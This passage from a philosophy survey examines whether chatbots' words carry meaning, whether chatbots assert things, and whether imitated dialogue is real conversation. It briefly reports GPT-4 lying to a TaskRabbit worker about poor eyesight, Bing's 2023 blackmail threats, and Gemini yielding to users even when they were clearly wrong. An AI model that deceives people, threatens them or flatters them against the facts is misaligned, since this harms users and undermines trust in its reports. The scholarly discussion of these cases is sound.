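Stone and Stojnić explain such slips with a standard picture from the psychology of speech. The idea someone wants to express activates a word in memory along with related words, and the person says the most active one. It is usually the intended word, though "tennis racket" sometimes comes out as "tennis bat". On their account, a speaker uses whichever word this process selects, and the word has the meaning it acquired through its history among speakers. "Racket" for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound, so these are two words.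 A language model learned from people who were using one or the other, and its internal states distinguish the two, so it outputs English words with their ordinary meanings.

On this account, as on intentionalism, what Sita said was false, because her mind selected the word for the animal. The two accounts differ only when the selected word isn't the intended one, and in those cases the example of the quiz contestant supports Stone and Stojnić.

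The slip leaves open whether meaning needs some intention. The contestant still meant to speak English, and an intentionalist could say that this was enough to make the conventions of English apply. Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as a move even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. The comparison supports their view, but a program's moves count partly because somebody built it to play chess. The conventions may therefore depend on someone's intention, even if it isn't the program's.

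Those who hold that words can have meaning without a speaker's intentions also need to explain what settles whom a pronoun refers to. They argue that rules for connecting sentences do this, rather than intentions. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two similar events. An intentionalist would reply that the connection between the clauses is only a clue to whom the speaker had in mind.

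To answer this, Stone and Stojnić borrow an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher, the only woman mentioned, but people hear a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her". If the rule linking "her" to Reagan were only a clue to the speaker's intention, people would overrule it and understand "her" as Thatcher.

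This is fairly good evidence that a rule is at work. But something still has to make the sentence about Phil a report of a result rather than a comparison, and with a human speaker that seems to depend on what she was trying to say. Stone and Stojnić would presumably appeal again to the process that produced the sentence. They can cite studies of the networks' inner workings for the senses of words, but for connections between sentences they mainly point to the coherence of chatbots' text. The red glasses example is therefore harder for them to explain than the bat example.

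### Meaning borrowed from writers or builders

Other philosophers look for the source of meaning in the people who wrote the system's training text or those who built the system.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) takes the first approach. Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. He refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

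A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's isolation from the world is no obstacle. The important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, as well as whether a model can implicitly intend to use words as the community does.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) require no such intention. On their view, a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be talking about the boxer Muhammad Ali. But this objection again assumes that the model represents a name the same way in every context.

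Their better objection comes from Saul Kripke, whose work made this picture of names famous. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when she calls the aardvark. Kripke concluded that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person or thing. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* argues that the design of a language model can take the place of this intention. Koch's later reply to Green, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, adds that people need the intention because they are free to abandon a name's existing use, whereas developers build a model to continue it.

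A model can also produce a name that isn't in its training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matched Robespierre's. Because the name is new, it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that a model's text gets its meaning from its training text, but they conclude that new names make this idea awkwardly complicated. They think such cases are evidence that models have intentions, at least on the view that to have an intention is to be best interpreted as having one. Stone and Stojnić see no need to attribute intentions to the model. They argue that a friend who wrote the same text while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, would still have written about Robespierre.

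Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, doubts that models inherit reference at all. He argues, partly from ChatGPT's own description of how it works, that training uses people's posts as data about sequences of words, much as someone could count the word "and" in philosophy books without caring what Kant was saying. He attributes meaning to the designers' intentions instead. A thermostat's temperature display and a printer's low-cartridge warning are true or false because people designed the devices to state truths, even though the devices themselves intend nothing. Wheeler applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT, whose designers wanted it to give true and relevant answers.

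Stone and Stojnić accept such an explanation for older systems, whose designers decided what each message would report. But no designer decided that "those pieces" would refer to Guinzburg's essays. A general wish for a system to produce true sentences doesn't determine what any particular sentence means.

Green proposes a simpler defence. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a language, whether or not one understands them. The woman with the grammar book performs such an act. Dust that settles on the floor in the shape of the same letters doesn't, because grammar played no part in forming them. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meaning.

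Koch objects that Austin's speaker must utter the words "as belonging to" the language, which requires an intention. If a fluent speaker coughs and it sounds exactly like "go", she hasn't said "go". This is a reasonable reading of Austin, but Green can rule out the cough without mentioning intentions. The speaker's grasp of English played no part in producing her cough, whereas what a model has learned about grammar helps produce its sentences.

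### Hidden workers and a tourist in a shop

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right that ChatGPT's sentences to Guinzburg were ordinary English and false, it doesn't follow that ChatGPT took part in a conversation with her. They imagine an exchange like hers coming from three sources: very fast human workers hidden behind the screen, a mindless program that stitches together passages from other texts, and a neural network. On their view, the words mean the same in all three cases. But the hidden workers would be talking to Guinzburg and the stitching program, by Cohen's standard, would not, so the meaning of the words can't explain the difference. Google's Smart Reply is a real example. When it suggests "Sure!" in response to a lunch invitation, the word means yes before the user taps it, but the software isn't accepting the invitation.

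The opposite verdict, that ChatGPT's sentences say nothing, seems more useful to Cohen, since ChatGPT can then hardly have been telling Guinzburg anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach this verdict from the premise that models have no communicative intentions, which is already most of what Cohen needs. Readers who grant him that premise can skip the question of meaning, while the argument gives those who reject it no reason to accept the conclusion.

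People can also take part in an exchange without using meaningful words. A tourist who shares no language with a shopkeeper can point, hold up fingers and shake her head until they agree on a price. She has an aim and tries another gesture when one fails. The lonely octopus in Bender and Koller's story could have met Cohen's standard if he had kept trying to hold the islander's attention, whether or not his messages meant anything.

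Whether a chatbot's words have meaning matters more for what people can complain about. If "I am actually reading them" is a meaningful English sentence, it was false, and Guinzburg is entitled to object to it. That doesn't show that anyone asserted it, since the woman in the kitchen also read out something false about her dog without claiming anything.

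## Can a chatbot assert something and answer for it?

People who assert something become answerable for it. Suppose a neighbour tells Leila that the pharmacy on Mill Road is open on Sundays. If she asks how he knows, he should give a reason or take the claim back. If she goes on a Sunday and finds it shut, she has a complaint against him in particular.

This test of taking part in a conversation differs from Cohen's, which is whether a speaker aims at an effect and keeps trying. A baby who cries until somebody brings milk does both, but she hasn't made a claim anyone could challenge. A neighbour who mutters the opening hours without caring whether Leila hears has hardly any aim, but Leila can still ask him how he knows.

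Suppose a chatbot tells Leila, "Yes, it's open until four on Sundays." Even if these words have their ordinary meaning, the chatbot may not have asserted anything.

### Five verdicts on one answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "account of assertion" to mean a theory of what a speaker does in asserting something. Whether the chatbot asserted that the pharmacy is open depends on which account is right.

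Liars assert things they don't believe, so some early accounts were too strong in requiring a speaker to believe what she asserts. A weaker version requires only that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve it. Grice's account adds that someone who tells Leila the pharmacy is open must intend her to believe it partly because she recognises that intention.

A third approach ties assertion to the purpose of the output. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that an asserter must produce outputs with "descriptive functions", meaning that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet this condition, because its sentences only have to be probable, but a model with suitable further training may.

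Other philosophers explain assertion by what happens between people. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, one influential view is that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. One test of that commitment is how the speaker behaves. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) write that people expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the reasons for it, not contradict it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. A stricter test is whether the speaker has anything to lose by being wrong.

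| What the account requires | Did the chatbot assert that the pharmacy is open? |
|---|---|
| Being able to believe or disbelieve it | Perhaps, if some internal state works enough like a belief |
| Grice's three intentions | No experiment has found them all |
| An output whose function is to inform | Probably for a post-trained assistant, not for a plain text predictor |
| Defending or withdrawing the claim as the challenge deserves | Partly, depending on how it handles the challenge |
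| Having something to lose by being wrong | No, unless the chatbot has interests |

### Wrong answers on purpose

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann, whom Williams and Bayne cite among the objectors, argued in 2024 that language models cannot yet perform speech acts. Like Cohen, Gubelmann thinks the models lack intentions, which speaking requires because it is a kind of action.

Gubelmann proposes testing whether a system has intentions by asking whether we can distinguish its malfunctions from its doing something wrong on purpose. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to hunt deer and gets useless advice. If ChatGPT had intentions, it would make sense to wonder whether it had misled the hunter to protect the deer. A police officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number. Gubelmann thinks a language model can only do something like misreading the plate.

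The explanation comes from Kant. A watch serves a purpose that its maker gave it, whereas even a single-celled organism has a goal of its own, which is to keep itself alive. Gubelmann groups language models with the watch, but the fit is imperfect. Parts of a network develop specific functions during training, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, that no engineer assigned to them. This is the reason for the qualification "for now".

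GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker is awkward for this view. GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight while following a written plan to make up an excuse, so "malfunction" describes the lie poorly. Gubelmann could reply that the testers had supplied the overall goal, but employers also set goals for human speakers. It is also hard to see why a drive to stay alive should affect whether something can tell Leila when a pharmacy shuts.

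*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory, and that performing speech acts requires understanding other minds. The first claim looks weakest for models trained by reinforcement learning, which try actions and learn from the results.

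### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

If asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, some sentences should be absurd to assert even though they could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." Both halves can be true, but asserting the first presents the speaker as believing that it is raining, and in the second she denies believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words off a sheet of paper.

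Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models detect this, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from three families. In a typical item, a character called Robin sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model judges whether this makes sense. Robin also says a harmless version ending "but that's okay" and a contradictory one ending "but it isn't". Over 200 such statements, the models as a group accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than the harmless one and more often than the contradiction, as people do. No family of models accepted it more often when it was reworded, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

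Zheng and colleagues then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks each student to read out a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and comments that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. But when Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", none of which was on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

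So most of the models distinguish asserting from reading aloud. The last part of the study examined whether they do this by thinking about what Robin knows and believes. A listener who reasons about a speaker should follow this rule:

$$L(s\mid u)\;\propto\;P(s)\;S(u\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is a situation Robin might be in, $P(s)$ is how likely it was before she spoke, and $S(u\mid s)$ is the probability that she would say $u$ in that situation. If a model gives Robin zero probability of saying $u$ in some situation, the product $P(s)\,S(u\mid s)$ is zero however common the situation is, so the model should never infer from $u$ that she is in it.

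Suppose Robin has seen the inspection results for a glass walkway and has crossed it safely many times, but it looks so dangerous that she believes it is unsafe. When Zheng and colleagues asked models what she would say in cases like this one, most answered that she would say it isn't safe, and would not say "It's safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that second sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, many of the same models accepted this one. With reasoning switched on, only one of the 12 models answered the two questions consistently in every situation. Depending on the model family, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that they had ruled out when describing what Robin would say.

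The models' written reasoning suggests that they reached the right answers another way. When the sentence came without a context, 70% of the traces rejected it by naming Moore's paradox or stating the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers", though they acknowledge that such traces may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The mismatch may also have a more charitable explanation, since a listener who has to account for a bizarre sentence may settle for the least bizarre explanation, even one she would have ruled out beforehand.

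All the questions were about Robin, so the study tests whether models know the rules of assertion, not whether those rules apply to them. A football commentator can likewise know the offside rule without being subject to it. Whether models have beliefs of their own to express is a separate question. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which researchers found a pattern of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along that pattern made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Such a pattern is at least somewhat like a belief. Researchers could also test whether a model withdraws its own earlier claim when they reverse this belief-like state.

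### The toddler who says "Zoo!"

Williams and Bayne think that the arguments for and against the view that chatbots make assertions both have force. They compare chatbots to young children. A toddler answers "Zoo!" when her father asks what she did today, and it is hard to decide whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may have a muddled idea of what a zoo is and little grasp of what her father already knows, but she can learn from correction, as when an adult tells her that what she calls a dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne call speech like hers "proto-assertion", and say it relates to assertion roughly as toddling relates to walking.

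Williams and Bayne think chatbots are at a similar stage, though with different strengths. A chatbot can give reasons for its claims, and it switches between modes, such as assertion and fiction, in ways that matter to its readers. If Leila asks for a short story about a pharmacy and the chatbot writes that it opens on Sundays, she has no grounds for complaint if the real one doesn't. In their view, most of the objections show that chatbots have the required capacities only in part. A chatbot that has never seen anything can't fully grasp "red", but neither can a person blind from birth, who still understands a good deal about it. Researchers have also found internal states that start a task, such as translating into Spanish, when inserted and interrupt it when removed. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may function partly as intentions do.

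Butlin and Viebahn argue that even fine-tuned chatbots can't make assertions, because other people can't sanction them. On their account, sanctioning a speaker requires that others keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can learn which chatbots to trust, and training on people's ratings may make a chatbot sensitive to those ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's chatbots are conscious or care about anything, and so little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for them.

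The third condition rules out a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. People keep track of its accuracy and it adjusts in response to their complaints, but it seems odd to say that it makes assertions or that its users have punished it. Williams and Bayne agree, but add that it can't explain or defend a reading. They suspect that if engineers added those abilities, people would be less sure that it can't make even proto-assertions.

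They may be right about the abilities and still be wrong about the act. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that it makes sense for something to be a promise or an assertion to some degree. A teenager's understanding of contracts grows gradually, but she becomes able to sign a binding one on a particular birthday. Similarly, a list of the features the chatbot shares with human speakers won't settle whether Leila has a complaint against it. The comparison with toddlers also leaves out the adults, who correct a child partly because they expect her to answer for herself one day, and who answer for her in the meantime.

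### Closing the tab

Almotahari (2025) approaches the question in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* by considering what we owe to chatbots. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes her an apology or an explanation, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is still answering.

Almotahari builds an argument on this difference. A cooperative speaker gives proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation and acts accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who receives this respect ought to return it, because otherwise he benefits from his partner's efforts without doing his share. If chatbots had such respect for us, we would therefore owe it to them. But we don't owe them this respect, so they must not have it for us, which means they aren't cooperative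 speakers. Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for passing on knowledge in the way people do when a conversation goes as it should. This requires the ability to cooperate, so present-day chatbots can't assert anything.

The argument is clever because it doesn't require anyone to look inside the chatbot. It also counters the view that a chatbot's imitation of respect would do just as well. If the imitation did everything respect does, it would oblige us to respect the chatbot in return, and Almotahari thinks it plainly doesn't.

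But there is another explanation for why nobody apologises to a chatbot for leaving mid-conversation. Walking off in the middle of a conversation with a friend wrongs her because it can hurt her and because she wanted to finish. A chatbot might reliably take its user's goals into account and still be impossible to wrong. Almotahari suggests that we owe this respect only to speakers who are open to a particular kind of harm, such as feeling small, and that present chatbots aren't. If that vulnerability creates the obligation, then the lack of an obligation to chatbots shows that they lack the vulnerability, not that they ignore what their users want.

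Almotahari also accepts that very young children can pass on knowledge without being cooperative speakers in this sense, and that in everyday language we can call what they say assertions. A three-year-old who tells her mother that there is a wasp in the kitchen is taking part in a conversation, whether or not we call what she says an assertion. So a chatbot could fail to assert in Almotahari's sense and still take part in a conversation.

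### Standing firm and giving way

In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) is doubtful about using intentions to answer the title's question, because people often make up their reasons afterwards, and training or a system prompt might give a chatbot something like goals. Piwek turns instead to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who described conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says "It's raining" must not then say that it isn't, and others may ask what entitles her to say so. Piwek defines speaking as a person's contribution to a social activity governed by norms. It requires caring about how others assess what one says, and engaging with their assessments of what other people say.

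Piwek tested this by asking two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenging their answers. Google's Gemini always agreed with the user, even when the user was clearly wrong. GPT-4o answered each challenge by saying it would recompute "to ensure absolute accuracy", and never conceded. Piwek calls both responses appropriate for a machine but nothing like those of a speaker who cares about what she has contributed.

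Multiplication is a good choice of subject. If Leila tells the chatbot that the pharmacy is shut on Sundays, her word is some evidence, since she may have just walked past it. Her word is hardly any evidence about the product of 347 and 286. That is 99,242, and a speaker who meets a flat "that's wrong" can defend it by taking 14 times 347 away from 300 times 347. Someone who answers for her claims should therefore withdraw the false ones far more often than the true ones:

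$$d = P(\text{withdraws}\mid \text{claim false}) - P(\text{withdraws}\mid \text{claim true})$$

A perfect speaker would score 1. A chatbot that always gives way would score 0, as would one that never gives way, because neither one's response depends on whether its answer was right, even though the stubborn one may look more committed to its answer. Piwek's examples are spot checks of two products in 2024, so we can't infer from them how today's models would score.

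A speaker who gives way on a true claim may still have asserted it. Suppose a junior clerk gives the correct total, her manager shouts that it's wrong, and she agrees with him. She asserted the total and then failed to stand by it. What she does next matters more. If she really accepts that the total was wrong, she will stop using it in her other sums. ChatGPT failed this part of the test when Cohen and Galescu corrected it about plan-based systems, because it thanked them and then repeated the mistake.

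A correct retraction can also fail to last. If Leila's neighbour learns that the pharmacy is shut on Sundays, he will presumably stop telling people that it's open then. A chatbot that retracts the same claim may repeat it to the next user, because the network keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends. Unless someone saves the correction for it, each user has to find the mistake again.

Piwek concludes that chatbots "haven't fully mastered" speaking. The title of the poster presenting the work, *Conversational large language models are speakers*, states the claim under discussion, not this conclusion. Piwek calls presenting automatic text generation as though it were speaking "the chatbot conceit", but leaves open what text generation would need in order to become speaking. The definition makes this question needlessly hard to answer because it requires the contribution to come from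 "a person". If only a person can count, no improvement in how a chatbot handles challenges would be enough.

### Could the company answer for it?

When a press officer announces that a factory will reopen in May, the company is committed to what the officer said. Perhaps a chatbot's maker, or whoever deploys it, is committed to what it says in the same way. The philosopher Philip Nickel made an early proposal of this kind in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes.

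This works well when somebody has clearly adopted the words. A user who taps Smart Reply's "Sure!" has accepted the invitation herself. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to explain its refund rules has at least invited passengers to treat the answers as its own. But nobody at the company that made Leila's general-purpose chatbot has a view about the pharmacy on Mill Road, and developers commonly warn users that their chatbots can make mistakes, which seems to disclaim some responsibility for the answers.

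Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, which Williams and Bayne endorse. If a spokesperson reads out a prepared statement, the company makes the assertion and she only delivers it. If she is free to answer questions in her own words, she makes her own claims about what the company thinks, and the company can blame her if she gets them wrong. A chatbot has no prepared statement to read out. If it resembles the spokesperson who answers in her own words, it needs the abilities that the appeal to the company was supposed to make unnecessary.

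Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that a company can answer for some of what its chatbot says. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But if a more advanced Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks blaming Amazon would be out of place. The commitment in an assertion is owed to a particular hearer, and here nobody seems to owe it.

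Löhr's argument relies partly on the device continuing to learn in its owner's home, which means the company can't predict or control what it says. Developers of today's chatbots have less of an excuse, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so they can test it before release. But being to blame for releasing an unreliable chatbot doesn't mean a company asserted each thing the chatbot wrote, just as a firm may have to pay for damage caused by a faulty kettle without having asserted anything.

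Löhr thinks we could either widen our idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first option. The second may be less troubling than it sounds, because people already say that a timetable "says" the train leaves at six, and they complain to the railway when it doesn't.

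## When does imitating a conversation amount to having one?

Cohen said that chatbots imitate dialogue, but imitating an activity can sometimes amount to doing it. A program that simulates addition does add. Given 7 and 5, it outputs 12, and a shopkeeper can rely on that answer as much as on a sum done on paper. A program that simulates a storm, however, doesn't make anything wet. Whether a chatbot's conversation is only an imitation depends on whether dialogue is more like addition or more like a storm.

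An ordinary case helps to compare the answers. Omar's radiator is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. A chatbot tells him that air is trapped inside and explains how to let it out through a small valve. He does so, and the top warms up. The next evening he writes in the same chat, "It's hot now, but the boiler pressure has dropped. Did I break it?" The chatbot answers that letting out air often lowers the pressure and explains how to top up the system.

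### Sums, storms and weddings

The example of the simulated storm comes from the philosopher John Searle's paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A simulated storm stays inside the computer, but a chatbot's words reach a real person, and Omar's radiator did warm up. A conversation between two computer game characters that nobody is watching is closer to the storm.

Real words and real listeners aren't always enough to turn an imitation into the real thing. When two actors exchange wedding vows on stage, the audience hears every word, but the actors don't get married, because marrying also depends on who the speakers are and what the occasion is. Dialogue might be like addition, where the right results are enough, like a storm, which needs real water, or like a wedding, which needs people with the standing to marry.

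In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his sample exchange, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on this error, but he says that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine can therefore imitate a person convincingly by adding incorrectly. Conversely, a chatbot could fail to pass for a person and still hold a good conversation, for example by helping someone who knows it is a machine with a radiator problem.

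Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and used conversation as the test. Duncker (2020), in *Chatting with chatbots*, points out that Turing assumed, without saying so, that the players could communicate in writing. The game is therefore a poor test of whether the machine is really conversing, since it assumes from the start that the exchange consists of questions and answers.

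Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules to find which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, book and paper understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do everything in his head, and still not understand any Chinese.

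On this view, Omar's exchange lacks a partner who understands what a radiator is. Omar couldn't observe this, because the answers in the story are perfect by stipulation. The story counts against the chatbot only if a dialogue requires both parties to understand. That is plausible, but the story doesn't show it, so it needs a separate argument.

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. The machine looks up the conversation so far and outputs the next line, without doing any reasoning. Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it would do as well as a person in Turing's game.

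The table would be enormous. If a user could sensibly type any of $V$ messages at each of $N$ turns, it needs an entry for every possible history:

$$V+V^2+\dots+V^N\;\approx\;V^N$$

With 1,000 possible messages and 20 turns, that is about $10^{60}$ entries, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms.

Block argued that behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine is intelligent, because a table could produce the same behaviour. The sum also shows that a chatbot isn't such a table. Even a trillion weights are far too few to store one, so the network has to work out replies to histories that nobody foresaw. The experiments in which changing the internal state changed how a line of verse was built show a little of how it does this. If Omar had been using Block's machine, it would have answered his follow-up only because a programmer had imagined that exact exchange and written a reply.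 He could have discovered this by inspecting the machine, or by typing for more than an hour, when its stored replies would have run out.

### Learned by copying

"Imitation" can refer to how something learned to behave or to what it is doing now. Suppose a trainee doctor and an actor both follow a consultant and copy how she asks patients about pain. The trainee then treats patients, while the actor plays a doctor on television. Both learned by imitation, but only the actor is now imitating a consultation.

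Children learn to converse partly by copying. A toddler first says "bye-bye" because her father does. A few weeks later she says it when she wants her aunt to leave. If learning by imitation ruled out taking part in a conversation, neither she nor most adults could take part in one.

Whether someone is having a conversation doesn't depend on where they learned to do it. Someone who learned all her Portuguese from soap operas can still order lunch in Lisbon. Banknotes are different, because a perfect forgery is still a forgery even if every shop accepts it.

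How a behaviour was learned can still be evidence of what it amounts to. Connolly notes in *Conversations with Chatbots* that children learn gradually and mostly face to face, which is very different from a language model's initial training. A toddler who says "want" and points at a biscuit either gets it or doesn't, so from the beginning she can correct her copying by its results. Pretraining lacks this kind of feedback, although training by reward comes closer to it. This difference is a good reason to check whether a chatbot does what speakers do with their words, but it doesn't settle the question.

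### When a character speaks

A chatbot might also be imitating as an actor does, by playing a part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* develops this idea for a network with no post-training. The developer's prompt reads like the start of a script, with a helpful assistant as one of the characters. The network continues the script, and the user sees the assistant's lines.

The paper compares the network to a performer in improvised theatre because it doesn't settle on a character in advance, just as it didn't settle on an object in the game of twenty questions. The user can change the character, sometimes without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and told another that it loved them. On the role-play account, it was playing stock characters, since its training text is full of rejected lovers and rogue computers.

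In a theatre, a person plays the part. When a man dressed as Father Christmas asks a girl what she wants, she is talking to him, although she is wrong about who he is. According to the role-play account, there is nobody like him behind a chatbot. The network, on this account, has no beliefs or goals of its own, not even simulated ones, and the role-play goes "all the way down". On this view, if Omar was talking to anyone, he was talking to the character.

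Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, argues that the network doesn't know which participant it is. If two people swapped sides in the middle of a chess game, they would have to remake their plans and would probably play worse, whereas two chess programs would carry on as before. The comparison is fair for a plain text predictor, which continues either side of a conversation. It fits post-trained chatbots less well because their training favours the assistant's side. In tests by Naous and colleagues, they were noticeably bad at playing the user.

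The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds the search for the conversation partner's location interesting but thinks it reaches a dead end.

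For Omar, though, the answer makes some practical difference. A different computer may produce the second evening's reply, and the same network is meanwhile answering many other people. The text of the chat connects the two evenings. Because Omar returned to the same chat, the reply could link the drop in pressure to the valve he had opened. In a new chat without saved notes, he would have had to explain everything again. A plumber, by contrast, would remember him whichever number he rang. This is what we should expect if Omar's partner is the thread, and if he imagines that someone was waiting for him between the two evenings, he is mistaken. (The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this kind of mistake the "persistent interlocutor illusion", a phrase that the blog post *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* discusses.)

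On the role-play account, nobody behind the character believed the advice or cared whether it worked. In the paper's example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup states that France are the champions. A person who said so would be sincerely mistaken, whereas the network, using the same words, is playing a person who was well informed as of 2018. The paper also concedes that once role-play affects the world, through a user or through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". Here it affected the world through Omar, who opened a real valve. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) returns to the word "mere" in "mere role play" and asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of such characters as conscious.

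One remaining observable difference is how easily a user can replace the character. If Omar wrote that he was now talking to a reckless plumber, a network without post-training might start giving reckless advice, whereas a human plumber would ask him what he meant.

### The user's side of the pretence

Perhaps the user is the one pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. The theory of make-believe comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, regardless of why the banana was grown. Similarly, a text can serve as a prop even if nobody meant anything by it.

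In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary only imagined that she had a listener and didn't believe it, and it is rational to imagine something you believe is false.

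People can also learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find it by imagining a boot. Omar could likewise learn something true about radiators by imagining that a plumber is advising him, if the chatbot is reliable in the way a good map is. His follow-up is not a serious problem for Mallory either, since a car's navigation system also gives new directions when the driver misses a turn.

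On this account the exchange has no speaker, and any evidence that Omar is pretending lies in his behaviour. He follows the advice, but he doesn't offer to pay for the plumber's time or wonder whether the plumber has eaten. But it's doubtful that he is pretending, because he may never have considered whether the chatbot means what it writes. If he hasn't, he is neither deluded nor pretending.

Connolly sees some promise in Mallory's approach but points out that denying chatbots have beliefs would, strangely, also limit what people can imply when talking to them. Suppose Omar tells a chatbot that he doesn't own a radiator key, hoping it will suggest another way to open the valve. On Grice's account, he implies that he wants another way only if the chatbot can work out what he believes and he thinks it can. If chatbots can't suppose anything about what he believes, Omar hasn't implied anything,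 even if the chatbot responds by suggesting a screwdriver.

Connolly describes three ways out. We could say that chatbots have something that works like belief, deny that they are capable conversationalists except in a fiction, or require less of a conversational partner. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, for example, suggest that a partner might need only an objective rather than an intention. Someone can have an objective without believing that she can reach it, and perhaps without being conscious.

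In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant also treats chatting as a fiction, but adds that people can make the fiction real. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined, and a reply is usually an imaginary member of that class. If Omar asks for a letter of complaint to his landlord, he gets the kind of letter that somebody might have written. It becomes an actual complaint when he adopts the words as his own by signing and sending it, and anyone can see whether he has done so.

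### Communication that the receiver completes

In the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory, as Fenoglio explains it in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), communication needs three selections. The sender selects something to convey, such as the air in the radiator, and a way to put it. The receiver then has to distinguish what the message conveys from the act of conveying it, and interpret both. Communication is complete only at this third step, and the receiver's interpretation needn't match anything the sender had in mind.

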